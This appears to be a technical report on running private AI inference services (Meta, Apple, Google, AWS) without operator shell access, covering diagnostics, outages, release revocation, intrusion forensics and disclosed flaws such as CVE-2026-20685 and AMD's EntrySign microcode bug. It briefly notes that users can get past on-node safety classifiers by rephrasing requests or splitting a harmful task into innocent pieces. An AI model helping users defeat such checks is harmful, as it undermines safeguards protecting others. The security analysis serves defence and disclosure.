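Diagnostic commands need a rate limit because small answers add up. For example, a command might report whether the first word of the current request comes before or after a given word in the dictionary. Each answer is a single bit, but 16 of them are enough to pick out one word from 50,000. A limit of one query an hour would defeat this, since the request would finish long before the second query. The guest has to enforce the limit itself, and restarting the diagnostic service mustn't reset it.

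The last test catches commands that look like ordinary performance tools. For example, even though a command that traces "the slowest request of the past minute" doesn't name anyone, an operator who knows that a particular person has just sent a very long document could guess whose request it is.

A reviewer should also test commands in combination. For example, a command that makes a log more detailed and a command that returns the log could each pass review on its own, but together they recreate the request logging that the builder removed.

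### A fault that appears only in production

Suppose that after a weekly release, about one request in a million crashes the serving program. The crash report shows only that the program failed while copying text, and the tests before the release found nothing. Without access to the failing node, engineers can work through the following steps. (They may already have gone back to the previous release to restore service.)

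1. Compare versions. They count the crashes by software release, model, GPU firmware and machine. During an update at Meta, old and new guests run side by side for a while, which makes the comparison fairly clean. If one machine accounts for most of the crashes, its hardware is the likely cause. If only the new release crashes, they can start with what changed in it.

2. Replay synthetic requests. The engineers write a program that generates made-up prompts with the same mix of lengths and operations as the approved fields show in production. They have to send the requests at a realistic rate, because some faults appear only when a server is handling many at once.

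3. Reproduce the fault with a debugger. Once a synthetic request causes a crash, they run it on a staging or research node, where they can save a full core dump because no real user's data is present. Apple's research environment is useful for this. The guide's contents list, as recorded by ConductAtlas, includes a "shadow tunneling" feature that replaces some of the node's applications with controllable stand-ins, so that a researcher can make them misbehave on purpose. But the environment runs demonstration models on a Mac, and a fault that depends on a large model under heavy load may not appear there.

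4. Add an approved field. If the fault doesn't reappear, the engineers need a better clue from production. They might suspect text that mixes writing systems, and add a yes-or-no field to the crash report for that. Someone has to review the field for privacy, since in some places it could hint at who the user is.

5. Release again, wait for more crashes, and repeat. Once they have fixed the fault, they should remove the field.

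The second step can take many requests. If a fault affects one request in N at random, the chance of missing it in k × N requests is about e^(−k), so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3N requests. For a fault that affects one request in a million, that means three million synthetic requests, or about three and a half days on a node that handles ten a second. This assumes that synthetic requests trigger the fault as often as real ones do.

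The later steps are slow because each new field has to wait for a release. An engineer with a shell can check a dozen things in an afternoon, but with weekly releases, checking them one at a time would take three months. It therefore makes sense to add several fields at once. Five yes-or-no fields can distinguish 32 combinations of conditions in a single release, but they also reveal more about each request, so the privacy review has to consider them together.

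### Faults that resist this method

Rare memory corruption is probably the hardest fault to diagnose without logging in. One part of a program damages memory belonging to another, and the crash comes later, perhaps during a different user's request. The crash report then shows the code that used the damaged memory rather than the code that damaged it. With a core dump, an engineer could often recognise where the damaged bytes came from. Without one, engineers can run a build that checks every memory access and stops at the first bad one. Such builds are much slower, so a company would put one on only a few production nodes, as a logged release with the same filters as any other.

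Faulty accelerators are hard to diagnose because a GPU can return wrong numbers without reporting an error. Temperature and power readings help find an overheating GPU, but they may look normal on one that occasionally multiplies incorrectly. The node can test for this by running a fixed, made-up prompt and comparing the result with the expected one. It should run the test with no other requests on the GPU, since processing several together can slightly change the results even on healthy hardware. But if the GPU fails only when it is hot and busy, this test may pass every time, so engineers may have to replace the GPU on suspicion and test it elsewhere.

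Some failures depend on the exact text of a request. An odd sequence of characters might crash the program that splits text into tokens, and synthetic prompts may never include it. Tools that generate millions of strange inputs can find some of these cases. They help less when the model gives a bad answer without crashing, because the node can't detect the bad answer and so reports no error.

A user who encounters a bug could choose to export a report from WhatsApp and send it to Meta. The report includes the user's messages, the responses and the attestation. The feature is off by default, so most people won't have a report to send. The report also leaves out messages that are no longer on the phone, which could include the one that caused the fault.

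## Handling outages and intrusions without emergency access

Finding the cause of a rare crash can take weeks, but operators have to end an outage or deal with an intruder within minutes or hours. On an ordinary service, they would log in and do whatever seemed necessary. Google says that Private AI Compute prevents "human access to the data" even in emergencies that would normally justify such access.

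Google's claim concerns data, so it doesn't rule out staff stopping, moving or reinstalling servers. This reading is consistent with Google's stricter access list for running servers, which staff can relax only by reinstalling the server. But Google's November 2025 paper doesn't list the emergency actions that staff can still take. Meta and NVIDIA have published more about this.

### What operators can still do

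Operators keep five main actions, and they can take all of them without seeing a prompt:

- **Divert traffic.** The load balancer stops sending new requests to a node or a whole data centre. This is fast and easy to undo.
- **Restart or replace nodes.** This clears a frozen program or a slow memory leak. The new node has to start from an approved release and pass attestation before any phone will use it.
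- **Return to an earlier release.** This works if the earlier release is still valid and doesn't have a worse problem.
- **Revoke a release.** Users' devices then refuse any node running it, whoever started that node.
- **Disable the feature.** Meta says it would consider this if a vulnerability weakened its guarantees and no fix was available soon.

Disabling WhatsApp's message summaries would annoy people, but they could still read their messages. Switching off Bedrock would stop other companies' products from working, so Amazon would presumably try much harder to avoid it.

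NVIDIA's guidance for confidential model servers allows emergency access but defines it narrowly. The operator may relaunch or replace a confidential virtual machine, but gets neither unencrypted keys nor a login. Under the same guidance, a separate service releases production keys only to a node whose measurements match registered values. If an emergency repair changes a measured component, the service withholds the keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. Until then, the repaired node could start normally but be unable to decrypt its model.

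### What operators lose

Operators can no longer repair a running node. Suppose a program fills the disk with temporary files every six hours. An engineer with a shell would delete the files and perhaps schedule a job to keep deleting them. Without a shell, operators have to replace each node about every five hours until a corrected release is ready, which is tedious but can be automated.

Engineers also can't read the request that is causing a failure. This is most serious when a single request crashes every node it reaches. The user's phone gets an error and retries, the load balancer sends the request to another node, and that one crashes too. On an ordinary service an engineer would find the request in a log and block it, but on a private node they see a series of crashes with the same stack trace and can't tell who sent the request or what was in it. Meta's strict limit on retries, meant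 to stop operators from steering users towards particular nodes, should help here too.

The other two losses matter mainly during an intrusion. Operators can't copy a node's memory for analysis or watch what an intruder does inside it.

### A release that causes errors

In many outages, the lack of emergency access doesn't make much difference, because the cause is a recent change and the remedy is to undo it. An example is a hypothetical service that, like Meta's, issues a new base image every week and runs old and new nodes side by side during an update. The times and error rates in this example are invented.

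- **10:00.** Operators start the new release on 5% of the nodes.
- **10:20.** The approved counters show that 4% of requests are failing on the new nodes, against 0.1% on the old ones.
- **10:25.** Operators stop the update and direct new sessions to the old nodes.
- **10:40.** The remaining sessions on the new nodes have ended, and operators shut those nodes down.
- **11:00.** Replacement nodes running last week's release are carrying traffic.

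At its worst, the fault affected about 0.2% of all requests (4% of 5%). A shell would have saved very little time.

Operators can't move an open session to another node, because the phone has encrypted it to a particular node's key. The phone has to reconnect and resend its request. WhatsApp already sends the conversation history with every request, so the user loses only a few seconds.

The rollback depends on phones still accepting the old release. Meta's base images expire some weeks after Cloudflare signs their log entries. If the limit were three weeks, operators could go back only one or two releases. Rolling back also weakens security. Meta issues weekly images largely to pick up the latest Linux kernel fixes, so going back a week reopens any holes the new image closed. If one of those holes is serious, operators have to choose between an unreliable release, a vulnerable one and no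 service.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Operators can use these emergency actions only while the load balancer and the deployment system are working. A company's own tools can fail along with its service, as Facebook's did on 4 October 2021.

During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command to assess the capacity of the network linking Facebook's data centres, but it disconnected all of them. Facebook had a tool to catch such mistakes, but the tool had a bug. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that the outage lasted seven hours and also took down Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus. Recovery was harder because employees couldn't get into their offices or use the company's own security login.

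Santosh Janardhan, then Facebook's vice-president for infrastructure, acknowledged that its protections against unauthorized access had "slowed us down as we tried to recover", according to CIR Magazine's *‘Maintenance error’ cause of Facebook outage*. Janardhan still thought the trade-off worthwhile, because the protections help every day and such outages should be rare. Janardhan also promised more testing and drills.

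This is good evidence that access protections can lengthen an outage, but it doesn't show by how much, because the statement doesn't separate the delay they caused from the rest of the seven hours. The situation also differs from a private inference server's because Facebook's engineers had the authority to get in and needed time to do it, whereas nobody can get into one of Apple's nodes, however long they wait.

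The systems that divert traffic and replace nodes shouldn't depend on the service they are meant to restore, and operators should practise using these systems. No single command, even one on the approved list, should be able to restart or disconnect every node at once.

None of the four private inference services appears to have a public post-mortem of an outage, so outsiders can't tell whether the lack of shell access has ever delayed a recovery.

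### A release that proves exploitable

Replacing the company's own nodes doesn't fully fix a security hole in a release, because somebody who controls a host could keep the old release running, or start a new copy of it, and exploit the hole to read users' messages. The attestation would be genuine because the software is exactly what the company published, so phones would trust that copy until the release expires or the company revokes it.

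Meta keeps one revocation list for everything in its transparency log, and Cloudflare signs each new version. The phone gets the list from the node it is checking. A malicious host can't alter the list without breaking the signature, but it can withhold new versions so that the node keeps presenting an old one.

With a new list every three hours and signatures valid for 24, a revocation might go like this (the times are again invented):

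- **Monday 09:30.** A researcher reports that a specially written request can take over the serving program in the current release.
- **12:00.** Cloudflare signs the regular list. The release isn't on it because Meta is still checking the report.
- **12:05.** Meta confirms the flaw and decides to revoke the release. It starts replacing its nodes with last week's version, which doesn't have the flaw.
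- **15:00.** The next regular list names the release. Phones now refuse any node that runs the release and presents this list.
- **16:00.** Meta shuts down the last of its own nodes running the release.
- **Tuesday 12:00.** Monday's noon list expires. A host that has been withholding newer lists can no longer get phones to connect.

The danger lasted almost 24 hours from Meta's decision. If Meta had decided at 14:55, just before the next list, it would have lasted about 21 hours. In both cases, phones can accept the release until 24 hours after Cloudflare signed the last list that didn't include it. Publishing an emergency list at 12:10 wouldn't have stopped this attacker, who would have kept the noon copy.

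| Situation | How long after Meta's decision a phone might still accept the release |
|---|---|
| Meta shuts down its own nodes and nobody keeps a copy running | Until the last node stops, perhaps a few hours |
| A malicious host withholds new lists | 21 to 24 hours |
| The same, but Meta takes six hours to approve the revocation | 27 to 30 hours |
| Meta never revokes the release | Until the image expires, which could take weeks |

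These figures assume that the phone has the correct time and is starting a new session. A phone whose clock is a day slow might accept a list that expired yesterday. An open session could continue past the deadline, because the phone checks the attestation when it connects and Meta doesn't state a maximum session length.

A node's clock is harder to interfere with because AMD's processors give the guest a timer that the host can't influence. The guest sets it at startup from an authenticated time service. When the first server a phone contacts checks the model servers behind it, that server uses the later of its own time and the phone's. A host therefore can't keep an old list valid longer by turning a clock back.

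Meta also says nodes refresh their lists daily. This doesn't lengthen the window, because a list expires after 24 hours whether or not the node has fetched a new one. If nodes refreshed exactly once a day, though, a node that fetched a two-hour-old list would hold an expired one for the last two hours before its next refresh, and phones would refuse to connect to it. Nodes presumably refresh somewhat more often than that.

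### Shortening the window

Making signatures expire sooner would reduce the time a malicious host could go on using a revoked release, but it would reduce the time available to repair a failed signing system by the same amount. With a list every three hours and signatures valid for six, the host could use a revoked release for only three to six hours. But WhatsApp accepts nodes only if it has a valid list. If Cloudflare's signing system failed, Meta now has between 21 and 24 hours to get it working before phones start rejecting the entire service. With six-hour signatures, it would have between three and six.

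Meta could respond more quickly by disabling the feature for a day. Phones reach a node through Meta's load balancer, so Meta could stop requests from arriving while the old list expires. This protects users unless the attacker also controls the route to the node. It is probably the right choice when attackers are already using a flaw.

If an attacker keeps one vulnerable node in service for the full 24 hours, the damage depends on the node's share of the traffic. A node that handles ten requests a second would process 864,000 in that time. Random selection stops the attacker from choosing which users' requests the node receives, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests.

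Flaws in AMD's firmware can take longer to deal with. WhatsApp enforces a minimum firmware version that is built into the app, so raising it means waiting for people to install an update. Meta's log also lists the certificates of individual AMD processors. One revocation list covers everything in the log, so Meta could presumably withdraw particular machines within a day by the same method.

Apple has already had to fix an exploitable release of its node software. MITRE's entry for the file-path flaw, CVE-2026-20685, lists the release that fixed it, 5E290.3, but not the date when iPhones stopped accepting earlier releases. Users would need that date to know how long they were exposed, and providers should publish it for every security fix.

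### Investigating an intrusion

Restarting a node protects its users by clearing their data. Between restarts, Apple's own nodes periodically recycle the memory of programs that handle user data. Apple gives shared inference software on Google Cloud a short lifetime for similar reasons. An intruder who gets into one of these systems has to break in again after every reset.

But the same reset that cuts off an intruder may also destroy all evidence of the intrusion inside the node. Malicious software often exists only in memory, so investigators normally copy a machine's memory before they restart it. They can't make a readable copy on a private node, because the hypervisor can save the encrypted memory pages but only the processor has the key.

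Operators can save some evidence if they don't restart immediately. A sensible order would be:

1. Divert traffic from the node, so that no more users send data to it.
2. Cut the guest's connections at the host, apart from the diagnostic channel. The intruder then has almost no way to send anything out.
3. Run every approved diagnostic command and save the answers.
4. Copy the host's logs, the node's attestation records and the exact release it was running.
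5. Shut the node down.

This leaves some users' data in memory, within an intruder's reach, for a few extra minutes. That seems acceptable once the node is cut off, although a cautious company might restart at once if it wasn't sure of the second step. The diagnostic answers also need careful reading, because an intruder who controls the guest could falsify them.

Unlike their counterparts at an ordinary company, investigators know exactly which software the node started with, so they can run an identical copy in a laboratory and attack it themselves. But they will usually lack the intruder's request, because the node deleted it.

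A company could try to catch the next such request with a decoy, a node running a research build that records everything. Genuine phones would refuse to send it any data, but an attacker using their own program might not check. Some real users would see a failed connection whenever the load balancer sent them to the decoy, so a company could run only a few. Meta doesn't describe doing this.

The node could also save its own memory, encrypted so that several independent organisations would have to cooperate to decrypt it. That would preserve the evidence, along with every prompt in memory at the time. It would also amount to emergency access with a longer approval process, and a provider that built it could no longer say that nobody can read users' data.

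### What the remaining records can show

After a restart, investigators mostly have records from host monitoring of the kind Meta does and a history of attestations and key requests. NVIDIA recommends sending each attestation and key request to the company's security monitoring system with the virtual machine's identity, its image version and measurement, the policy in force, the time, the decision, and the reason for any refusal. These event records exclude prompts, keys and customer data.

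| Question | Host monitoring | Attestation and key-release records |
|---|---|---|
| Did an administrator log in to the host? | Yes, unless they disabled the monitoring first | No |
| Did someone attach a device or load a kernel module on the host? | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| Which approved release did the node start with? | Only what the host was told to launch | Yes |
| Did a modified release try to join the service? | Perhaps | Yes, as a failed check |
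| Did an attacker take over approved software while it was running? | Only through side effects, such as an odd connection | No |
| Did data leave the guest? | The time, size and destination of traffic, but not encrypted contents | No |
| Whose data was it? | Usually not | No |

The two records are most useful together against an insider. If an administrator logs in to a host at 02:10 and attaches a device at 02:14, and a guest on that host fails attestation at 02:20, investigators have a good place to start. The records help little when an attacker gets in through an ordinary-looking encrypted request. The host can log the request's arrival but not its contents, and the attestation stays valid because the release hasn't changed.

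A valid attestation can be misleading. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them of high severity, that the security firm Trail of Bits found before launch. One would have let an insider at Meta make a guest load malicious code through a settings file that the guest read after taking its measurements. That code could have copied every message to another server while the attestation still verified. Meta fixed this problem before launch.

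Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports the other finding, in which a Sentry Security researcher used CVE-2026-20685 to plant a configuration file on a node and make it send its logs to the researcher's server. The attestation didn't cover that file, so the modified node could look identical to a clean one. The logs exposed details such as the app making a request and the number of tokens in the prompt, but apparently no prompt text. The researcher tested this only in Apple's research environment. On a real node, a full restart should have erased the planted file, and with it the best evidence of where the logs were going.

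Trail of Bits also found a flaw that would have made replacing a hacked node almost useless. Attestations originally contained nothing specific to the phone's connection, so an attacker who broke into one guest could have copied its attestation and keys and run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely, even after Meta shut down the node. Meta fixed this by adding the random number that WhatsApp now checks, so the compromise ends when the node is shut down.

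After an ordinary breach, a company tells the people affected, but Meta and Apple have deliberately made it hard to work out who used a particular machine. They might know how many requests a compromised machine handled and still be unable to identify the users. If Meta published the identities of the affected machines, WhatsApp users who had turned on in-app reports could check for themselves, since a report includes the attestation of every protected machine that processed their data. Everyone else would get only a general warning.

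### Investigating misuse by users

The company also can't read a conversation to find out whether a user is doing something harmful, such as writing a fraudulent message or seeking help with a violent crime. On an ordinary service, staff can look at conversations that software flags as suspicious, but on a private service only software can examine them.

Meta's transparency log has entries for "thresholds for integrity checks" and for an "integrity database". Meta usually uses "integrity" to mean work against abusive content, so these entries presumably support automated checks inside the protected system. Meta doesn't explain how the checks work or what happens when one finds something.

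A check of this kind can refuse a request, give a more careful answer or show a helpline number. It could also add one to a count that leaves the node only when combined with thousands of others. It can't easily get a user banned, because the node doesn't know who the user is, though WhatsApp's anonymous credentials let Meta limit how many requests each person makes.

Critics can fairly say that relying on the software to refuse harmful requests is too weak. If it refuses a request, the user can rephrase it until it gets through, and no investigator will notice the repeated attempts. The servers treat every request independently, so a user can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and ask about each in a new conversation. If the software misses a serious crime, the company has no evidence to give the police. Its engineers also can't study the software's real mistakes, so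 they have to improve it using invented examples.

The main argument against letting the software alert a person is the number of false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If a flag only causes a refusal, about 10,000 people are briefly annoyed. If it sends the conversation to a reviewer, staff read the private messages of about 10,000 innocent people to find 95 harmful requests. A more accurate classifier would improve that ratio, but harmful requests are so rare that false alarms would probably still outnumber them.

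An alert would also create a new way to get text out of the node. A company, or a government with power over it, could change the rules to flag a political slogan or a particular person's name. Even a check that never sends an alert can block discussion of a subject, and people may reasonably object to software that screens their private messages at all.

The better compromise is probably to let users decide when a person sees a conversation. Someone who receives a threatening message can report it from their phone. Someone whose request the software wrongly refused could export a WhatsApp report and send it to Meta, if they had turned reports on. This gives investigators real examples without giving them access to the node, but it won't catch a user who misuses the service alone and has no reason to report it.

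Outsiders can partly monitor the checks. Meta logs the thresholds and the database, so a secret version for one user or one country would need its own log entry. WhatsApp's reports also include digests of the integrity models that a node has loaded. But Meta keeps its models private, so a researcher can see that the rules have changed but not what they now forbid.

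## Controlling boot configuration, software releases and firmware

Whoever approves a node's next software release can put a shell into it. The rules that block new code on a running node wouldn't stop this, because the shell would be part of the approved software and the node's attestation would be genuine. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation verifies that the intended software is running but doesn't guarantee that the software has no vulnerabilities or backdoors.

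This is the most serious objection to the claim that a company has shut out its own operators. The usual reply is that no single employee can make such a release and nobody can make one in secret. Outsiders can test whether a release could be made in secret, but they have to trust the company that no single employee can make one.

### From an engineer's change to a user's phone

Suppose an engineer at Meta adds a remote shell to the guest that handles WhatsApp requests. According to Meta, a release goes through roughly these stages:

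1. More than one person reviews the change. Meta then builds the software in a restricted environment that records where each part came from, so the engineer can't substitute a version compiled on a laptop.
2. The release system archives the finished image for researchers and sends its hash to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare adds the hash to the transparency log, with the time and a sequence number called an epoch, and returns a signature.
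4. Nodes running the image include that signature in their attestations. WhatsApp refuses to connect to a node that doesn't have one.
5. Meta releases the image to eligible researchers, who can search it for a shell.

Only the reviewers at the first stage can keep the shell out. Cloudflare signs a hash of the image, which doesn't show what the image contains. If the reviewers miss the change, or approve it because their managers or a court told them to, the image passes every later stage and phones send users' messages to servers running it.

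The later stages leave evidence. Meta can't use the image without a log entry, and it has committed to releasing the programs those entries refer to. A researcher who found the shell could prove that Meta had released it. This should deter a company that cares about its reputation, and perhaps a government that wants to keep its surveillance secret. Meta's systems also choose a node for each phone without knowing who the user is, so the altered software would have to run on many nodes to have a good chance of intercepting a particular person's requests.

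Outsiders can inspect more of Apple's process, because anyone can download its images. Apple provides tools that list the releases, check the log's consistency and fetch the programs for each release. Dittmar and colleagues note that users can also look up on their own devices which software handled their requests. Google allows only signed code and validated configurations to run, and publishes each program's hash before the program serves any traffic. At AWS, outsiders must rely on the company's own account of any internal review a Mantle release goes through.

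Meta's threat model includes an insider who plants a vulnerability in the software and exploits it later from outside. A competent insider wouldn't add an obvious shell, but a planted vulnerability can look like an ordinary mistake, so reviewers and researchers may both miss it. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* similarly argues that Apple's log makes it harder to replace a release silently but doesn't establish what each program, setting or model does with users' data.

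### When publication comes too late

Researchers can't inspect an image until the company provides it. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Meta normally makes images available as part of the release process, but holds them back when they contain a security fix that another company has shared in confidence. These embargoes typically last up to 90 days but can last longer.

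Both companies have a good reason for the delay. An attacker could compare the new image with the old one, work out what the fix changed, and use the flaw against everyone who hasn't yet installed the update.

But a bad release could be deployed and expire within that time. Suppose Meta logs an image containing a shell on 1 March and withholds the image under an embargo. If base images expire after three weeks, phones stop accepting it on 22 March. Researchers might first see it on 30 May, almost ten weeks after the last user sent it a message. They would still have proof of what happened, but too late to protect those users.

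Outsiders can at least see that a release exists, because its hash is in the log from the start. They can keep a list of entries without published images and ask about any that are overdue. A stricter design would have phones reject a release until its image had been public for, say, a week. That would give researchers a chance to warn people before any user was exposed, but it would also leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for a week longer. The company would want an exception for urgent fixes, which a dishonest company could use to deploy a bad release without the wait.

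### Checking the log itself

The log is useful as evidence only if its keeper can't alter it without detection. Many logs use a Merkle tree to make changes detectable. The keeper hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. Changing or removing any entry changes the root.

The keeper proves that an entry is in the tree by supplying the hashes needed to recalculate the root from that entry. A log of n entries requires about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each, which a phone can check easily. Anyone who saved an old root can use a similar proof to confirm that the current log still contains everything the old one did.

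Meta's log is a plain list without such proofs. WhatsApp checks Cloudflare's signature but cannot verify that the entry appears in the list researchers see. If Cloudflare signed a hash and left it off the list, phones would still accept the release. This could happen through collusion, a court order or the theft of Cloudflare's signing key.

The epochs are a partial remedy, because each signature's epoch number is one higher than the last. The reports that users can export from WhatsApp include the epoch, time and signature. A researcher could compare these reports with the entries Cloudflare makes available, and a signature with no matching entry would be strong evidence of a secret release. But the person affected would probably not have turned reports on.

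A dishonest keeper of a Merkle tree can maintain two trees and show one to researchers and the other to a victim's phone. To catch this, phones and researchers must compare roots, often with the help of independent witnesses who sign each root they see. Meta could adopt a Merkle tree without changing anything else about how it runs its nodes, and it is hard to see a good reason not to.

### Boot settings

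Some inputs can change a node's behaviour without a new release. A builder can measure each of these inputs so that any change shows up in the attestation, have the node check it and reject bad values, or restrict it so tightly that even a hostile value does no harm.

One thing to measure is the kernel command line, a short line of settings that the kernel reads when it starts. These settings can turn off security features, open a console or name a different program to run first. On a virtual machine, the host normally supplies them. If the attestation left them out, an operator could start an approved image with unapproved settings, and phones wouldn't detect the change.

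On Meta's nodes, AMD's secure processor includes the command line in the first measurement, the launch digest. The digest also covers the guest's startup firmware, the kernel and the initrd, a small temporary file system that the kernel uses during boot. The initrd contains the expected hash of the main file system, which contains the programs that check everything loaded afterwards.

If the host changes one file in the main file system, the file system's hash no longer matches the expected hash in the initrd, and the check fails. The host could edit the expected hash too, but that would change the initrd and therefore the launch digest, so WhatsApp would reject the node. Every later layer depends on the first measurement, and the protection fails wherever a program reads something that no earlier layer has checked. Trail of Bits found one such gap, a settings file, before WhatsApp's launch.

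The host also supplies ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the kernel. These tables can contain small programs that the kernel runs, so a malicious table could run code inside the guest. Meta has changed the guest's startup firmware to check for corrupted tables.

### Files and settings that arrive later

After the guest starts, it still needs files from the host. The host sends them over two channels, one that closes before any user's request arrives and one that stays open. The list of withdrawn releases changes every few hours, so the guest can't measure it at launch and has to check each copy's signature and expiry time instead.

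A guest that checks a file controlled by the host should first copy the file into its private memory and then check the copy. If it checks the original and copies it afterwards, the host can swap the file in between. Meta's loader copies containers before measuring them. But Meta describes the files on the two channels as validated "before being copied" into the guest's memory, which is the unsafe order. That may just be loose wording, so an assessor should find out which order the code follows.

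Genuine firmware can be dangerous if it is old. When Meta's guest starts, it compares its GPU's firmware with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and the host delivers. A malicious host could install an old, flawed version of the firmware and supply NVIDIA's genuine values for that version, and the check would pass. Meta prevents this by hard-coding the permitted versions of the GPU's startup firmware in the guest's checking code. It does the same for NVSwitch, the chip that connects several GPUs.

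Settings that change while a node is running are harder to control. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) argue that attestation for confidential virtual machines is limited to measurements taken at boot and so misses much of what happens later. Apple's nodes accept changes to settings while running. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured mentions settings, "cloud-distributed assets" and an appendix on the programs that read the settings. An assessor should check, for each program in that appendix, what the worst permitted value of each setting could do.

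Most of these settings are probably harmless. An operator who changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60 gains nothing, and one who sets it to zero only breaks the service. Settings that control where logs are sent, turn on more detailed logging or loosen a filter are much more dangerous, and a builder should fix their values in the release.

System prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, can also change what data leaves a node. Meta's prompts have log entries, but Meta keeps their contents private. Among other things, these prompts tell the model to minimise the personal information it puts into web searches, which leave the protected system unencrypted. A new prompt could instead tell the model to include as much as it can. Five queries of 100 characters could expose up to 500 characters for each message the user sends. Researchers would see that the prompt had changed but not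 how. The length limits help, and somebody would probably notice because users can see each query in the app. But Meta could remove most of the doubt by letting researchers read the prompts that control searches.

| Input | What a hostile version could do | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel command line | Switch off protections or start a different program | Measure it at launch |
| ACPI tables | Run the host's code in the guest's kernel | Check them before the kernel uses them |
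| Containers and model files | Replace the serving software or the model | Copy them in, then compare their hashes with the log |
| List of withdrawn releases | Keep a vulnerable release in use | Check the signature and expiry time |
| GPU reference values | Make old, flawed firmware look correct | Build the permitted versions into the guest |
| Timeouts and similar numbers | Slow or stop the service | Accept only values in a fixed range |
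| Destination for logs | Send logs to an attacker | Fix it in the release |
| System prompts | Put private details into web searches | Log them, let researchers read them, and limit the searches |

### CVE-2026-20685

The flaw in Apple's node software shows what can happen when one of these inputs goes unchecked. Drinor Selmanaj, the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, found the flaw, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026).

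The first program to run on one of Apple's nodes is darwin-init. As Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, it fetches the node's configuration, downloads the software packages listed there, unpacks and installs them, and then restarts everything above the kernel to start the normal services. It runs as root because it has to install system software, and it runs before the services that protect a running node have started.

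darwin-init didn't check where files would end up when it unpacked certain packages. A specially made package could therefore write files as root outside its own folder, on the writable part of the node's storage.

Two safeguards should have prevented this. The configuration can include a hash for each package, which lets the node detect a substitute. But the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. Apple's code also passed the package settings to a validation function, but in the published source that function was empty, so it accepted any settings.

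Selmanaj used the flaw to plant a settings file for splunkloggingd, the program that sends logs off the node, and made it send them to Selmanaj's own server. Apple's trust cache should have blocked any new program, but the attack only needed to give unapproved settings to one that was already approved.

The planted file survived the restart at the end of the boot process because that restart doesn't reset the Secure Enclave, which holds the storage keys. Attestation didn't cover the file, so the node still appeared uncompromised.

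The redirected logs contained records of node events and details of individual requests. According to Cyber Security News, these details included identifiers for the app and the request, the type of work, information used to group devices, the number of tokens read and written, and response times. Apple's source code reportedly marks some of these as information that nodes shouldn't log publicly. The logs don't seem to have included prompt text, but the token count gives the length of a prompt, and together with the app's identifier it might show that somebody had just asked for a summary of a very long document.

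To carry out the attack, someone had to supply the configuration that a node used while starting. The altered package also had to install properly, because a node that can't install a package never finishes booting. In the entry published by MITRE, Apple describes the attacker as someone "in a privileged network position". A stranger on the internet wouldn't normally have that position, but an operator of the network that sets up the nodes might. Operators might therefore use a flaw like this to regain some of their view into a node after a company has removed the shell. Selmanaj tested the attack only in Apple's research environment, so nobody has publicly shown that a production node would have accepted the same configuration.

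Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3, and the public entry followed on 18 May 2026, listing every earlier release as affected. Apple describes the fix as "improved validation" of file paths, which closes the route Selmanaj used. The description doesn't cover whether the hash is now mandatory, whether the empty function now does anything, or whether attestation now covers the settings that splunkloggingd reads. The last question is the most important, because another flaw that lets someone write to the same storage could have the same result.

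The entry also has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Cyber Security News wrongly attributes the score to Apple. CISA rated the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none, which is odd for a flaw that let an attacker write files as root. With integrity also rated high, the standard formula gives 8.1.

Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, more than the $100,000 it advertises for running unattested code from a similar position. On 31 July, Sentry promised a more detailed technical paper within weeks, but none seems to have appeared.

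A builder can avoid both failed safeguards with little work. The node should refuse any package that arrives without a hash, and the hash should come from the signed release rather than from the configuration that names the package. An unfinished validation function should reject everything, because the programmer will notice the gap the first time a node fails to start, whereas a function that accepts everything can go unnoticed for years.

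### Processor microcode

Firmware can compromise a guest even when the guest's own software has no flaws. In AMD's design, the trusted parts include the secure processor's firmware and the main processor's microcode, and *SoK* (2025) notes that both are upgradeable. Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor that determines how it carries out some program instructions. AMD signs its microcode updates, and the processor is supposed to reject any that AMD hasn't signed.

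In early 2025, researchers disclosed on the public security mailing list oss-sec that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function when checking the signatures on microcode updates. Someone with administrator rights on the host could therefore make the processor accept malicious microcode. The researchers built such updates for Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors and warned that an attacker could use them against guests protected by SEV-SNP. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* calls the flaw EntrySign and lists Zen 5 as affected too.

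For example, if malicious microcode made the processor's random-number instruction return numbers the attacker could predict, a guest that used the instruction to create its encryption keys would create predictable ones. The attacker could then read the guest's traffic, even though the guest's software and launch digest would be correct.

The attack needs the access that Meta leaves to its host administrators, so it is a concrete example of the risk that Apple reduces by removing host logins. (Apple's machines in Google's data centres use Intel processors, so this particular flaw doesn't affect them.)

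AMD fixed the signature check and let users confirm the fix through attestation. Each AMD chip contains a secret, which it combines with the version numbers of its firmware and microcode to create the key that signs its attestations. A chip running old firmware can't create the key for a newer version, so it shouldn't be able to produce an attestation that shows it as updated. WhatsApp has a built-in list of minimum versions and rejects anything older. The first server a phone contacts checks the model servers behind it, using its own minimum or the phone's, whichever is higher.

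The minimum version must be set for each processor generation. In its bulletin, AMD gives the minimum SNP firmware version as 0x18 (24) for Milan processors and 0x17 (23) for the next generation, Genoa. A client that required 23 for both would accept a vulnerable Milan machine. Every server also needs the fix installed. According to Ubuntu, the complete fix requires an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, and the update that Linux distributions ship only adds support for attesting to the fix. AMD released the corrected packages to manufacturers in December 2024, and each manufacturer then had to prepare its own update.

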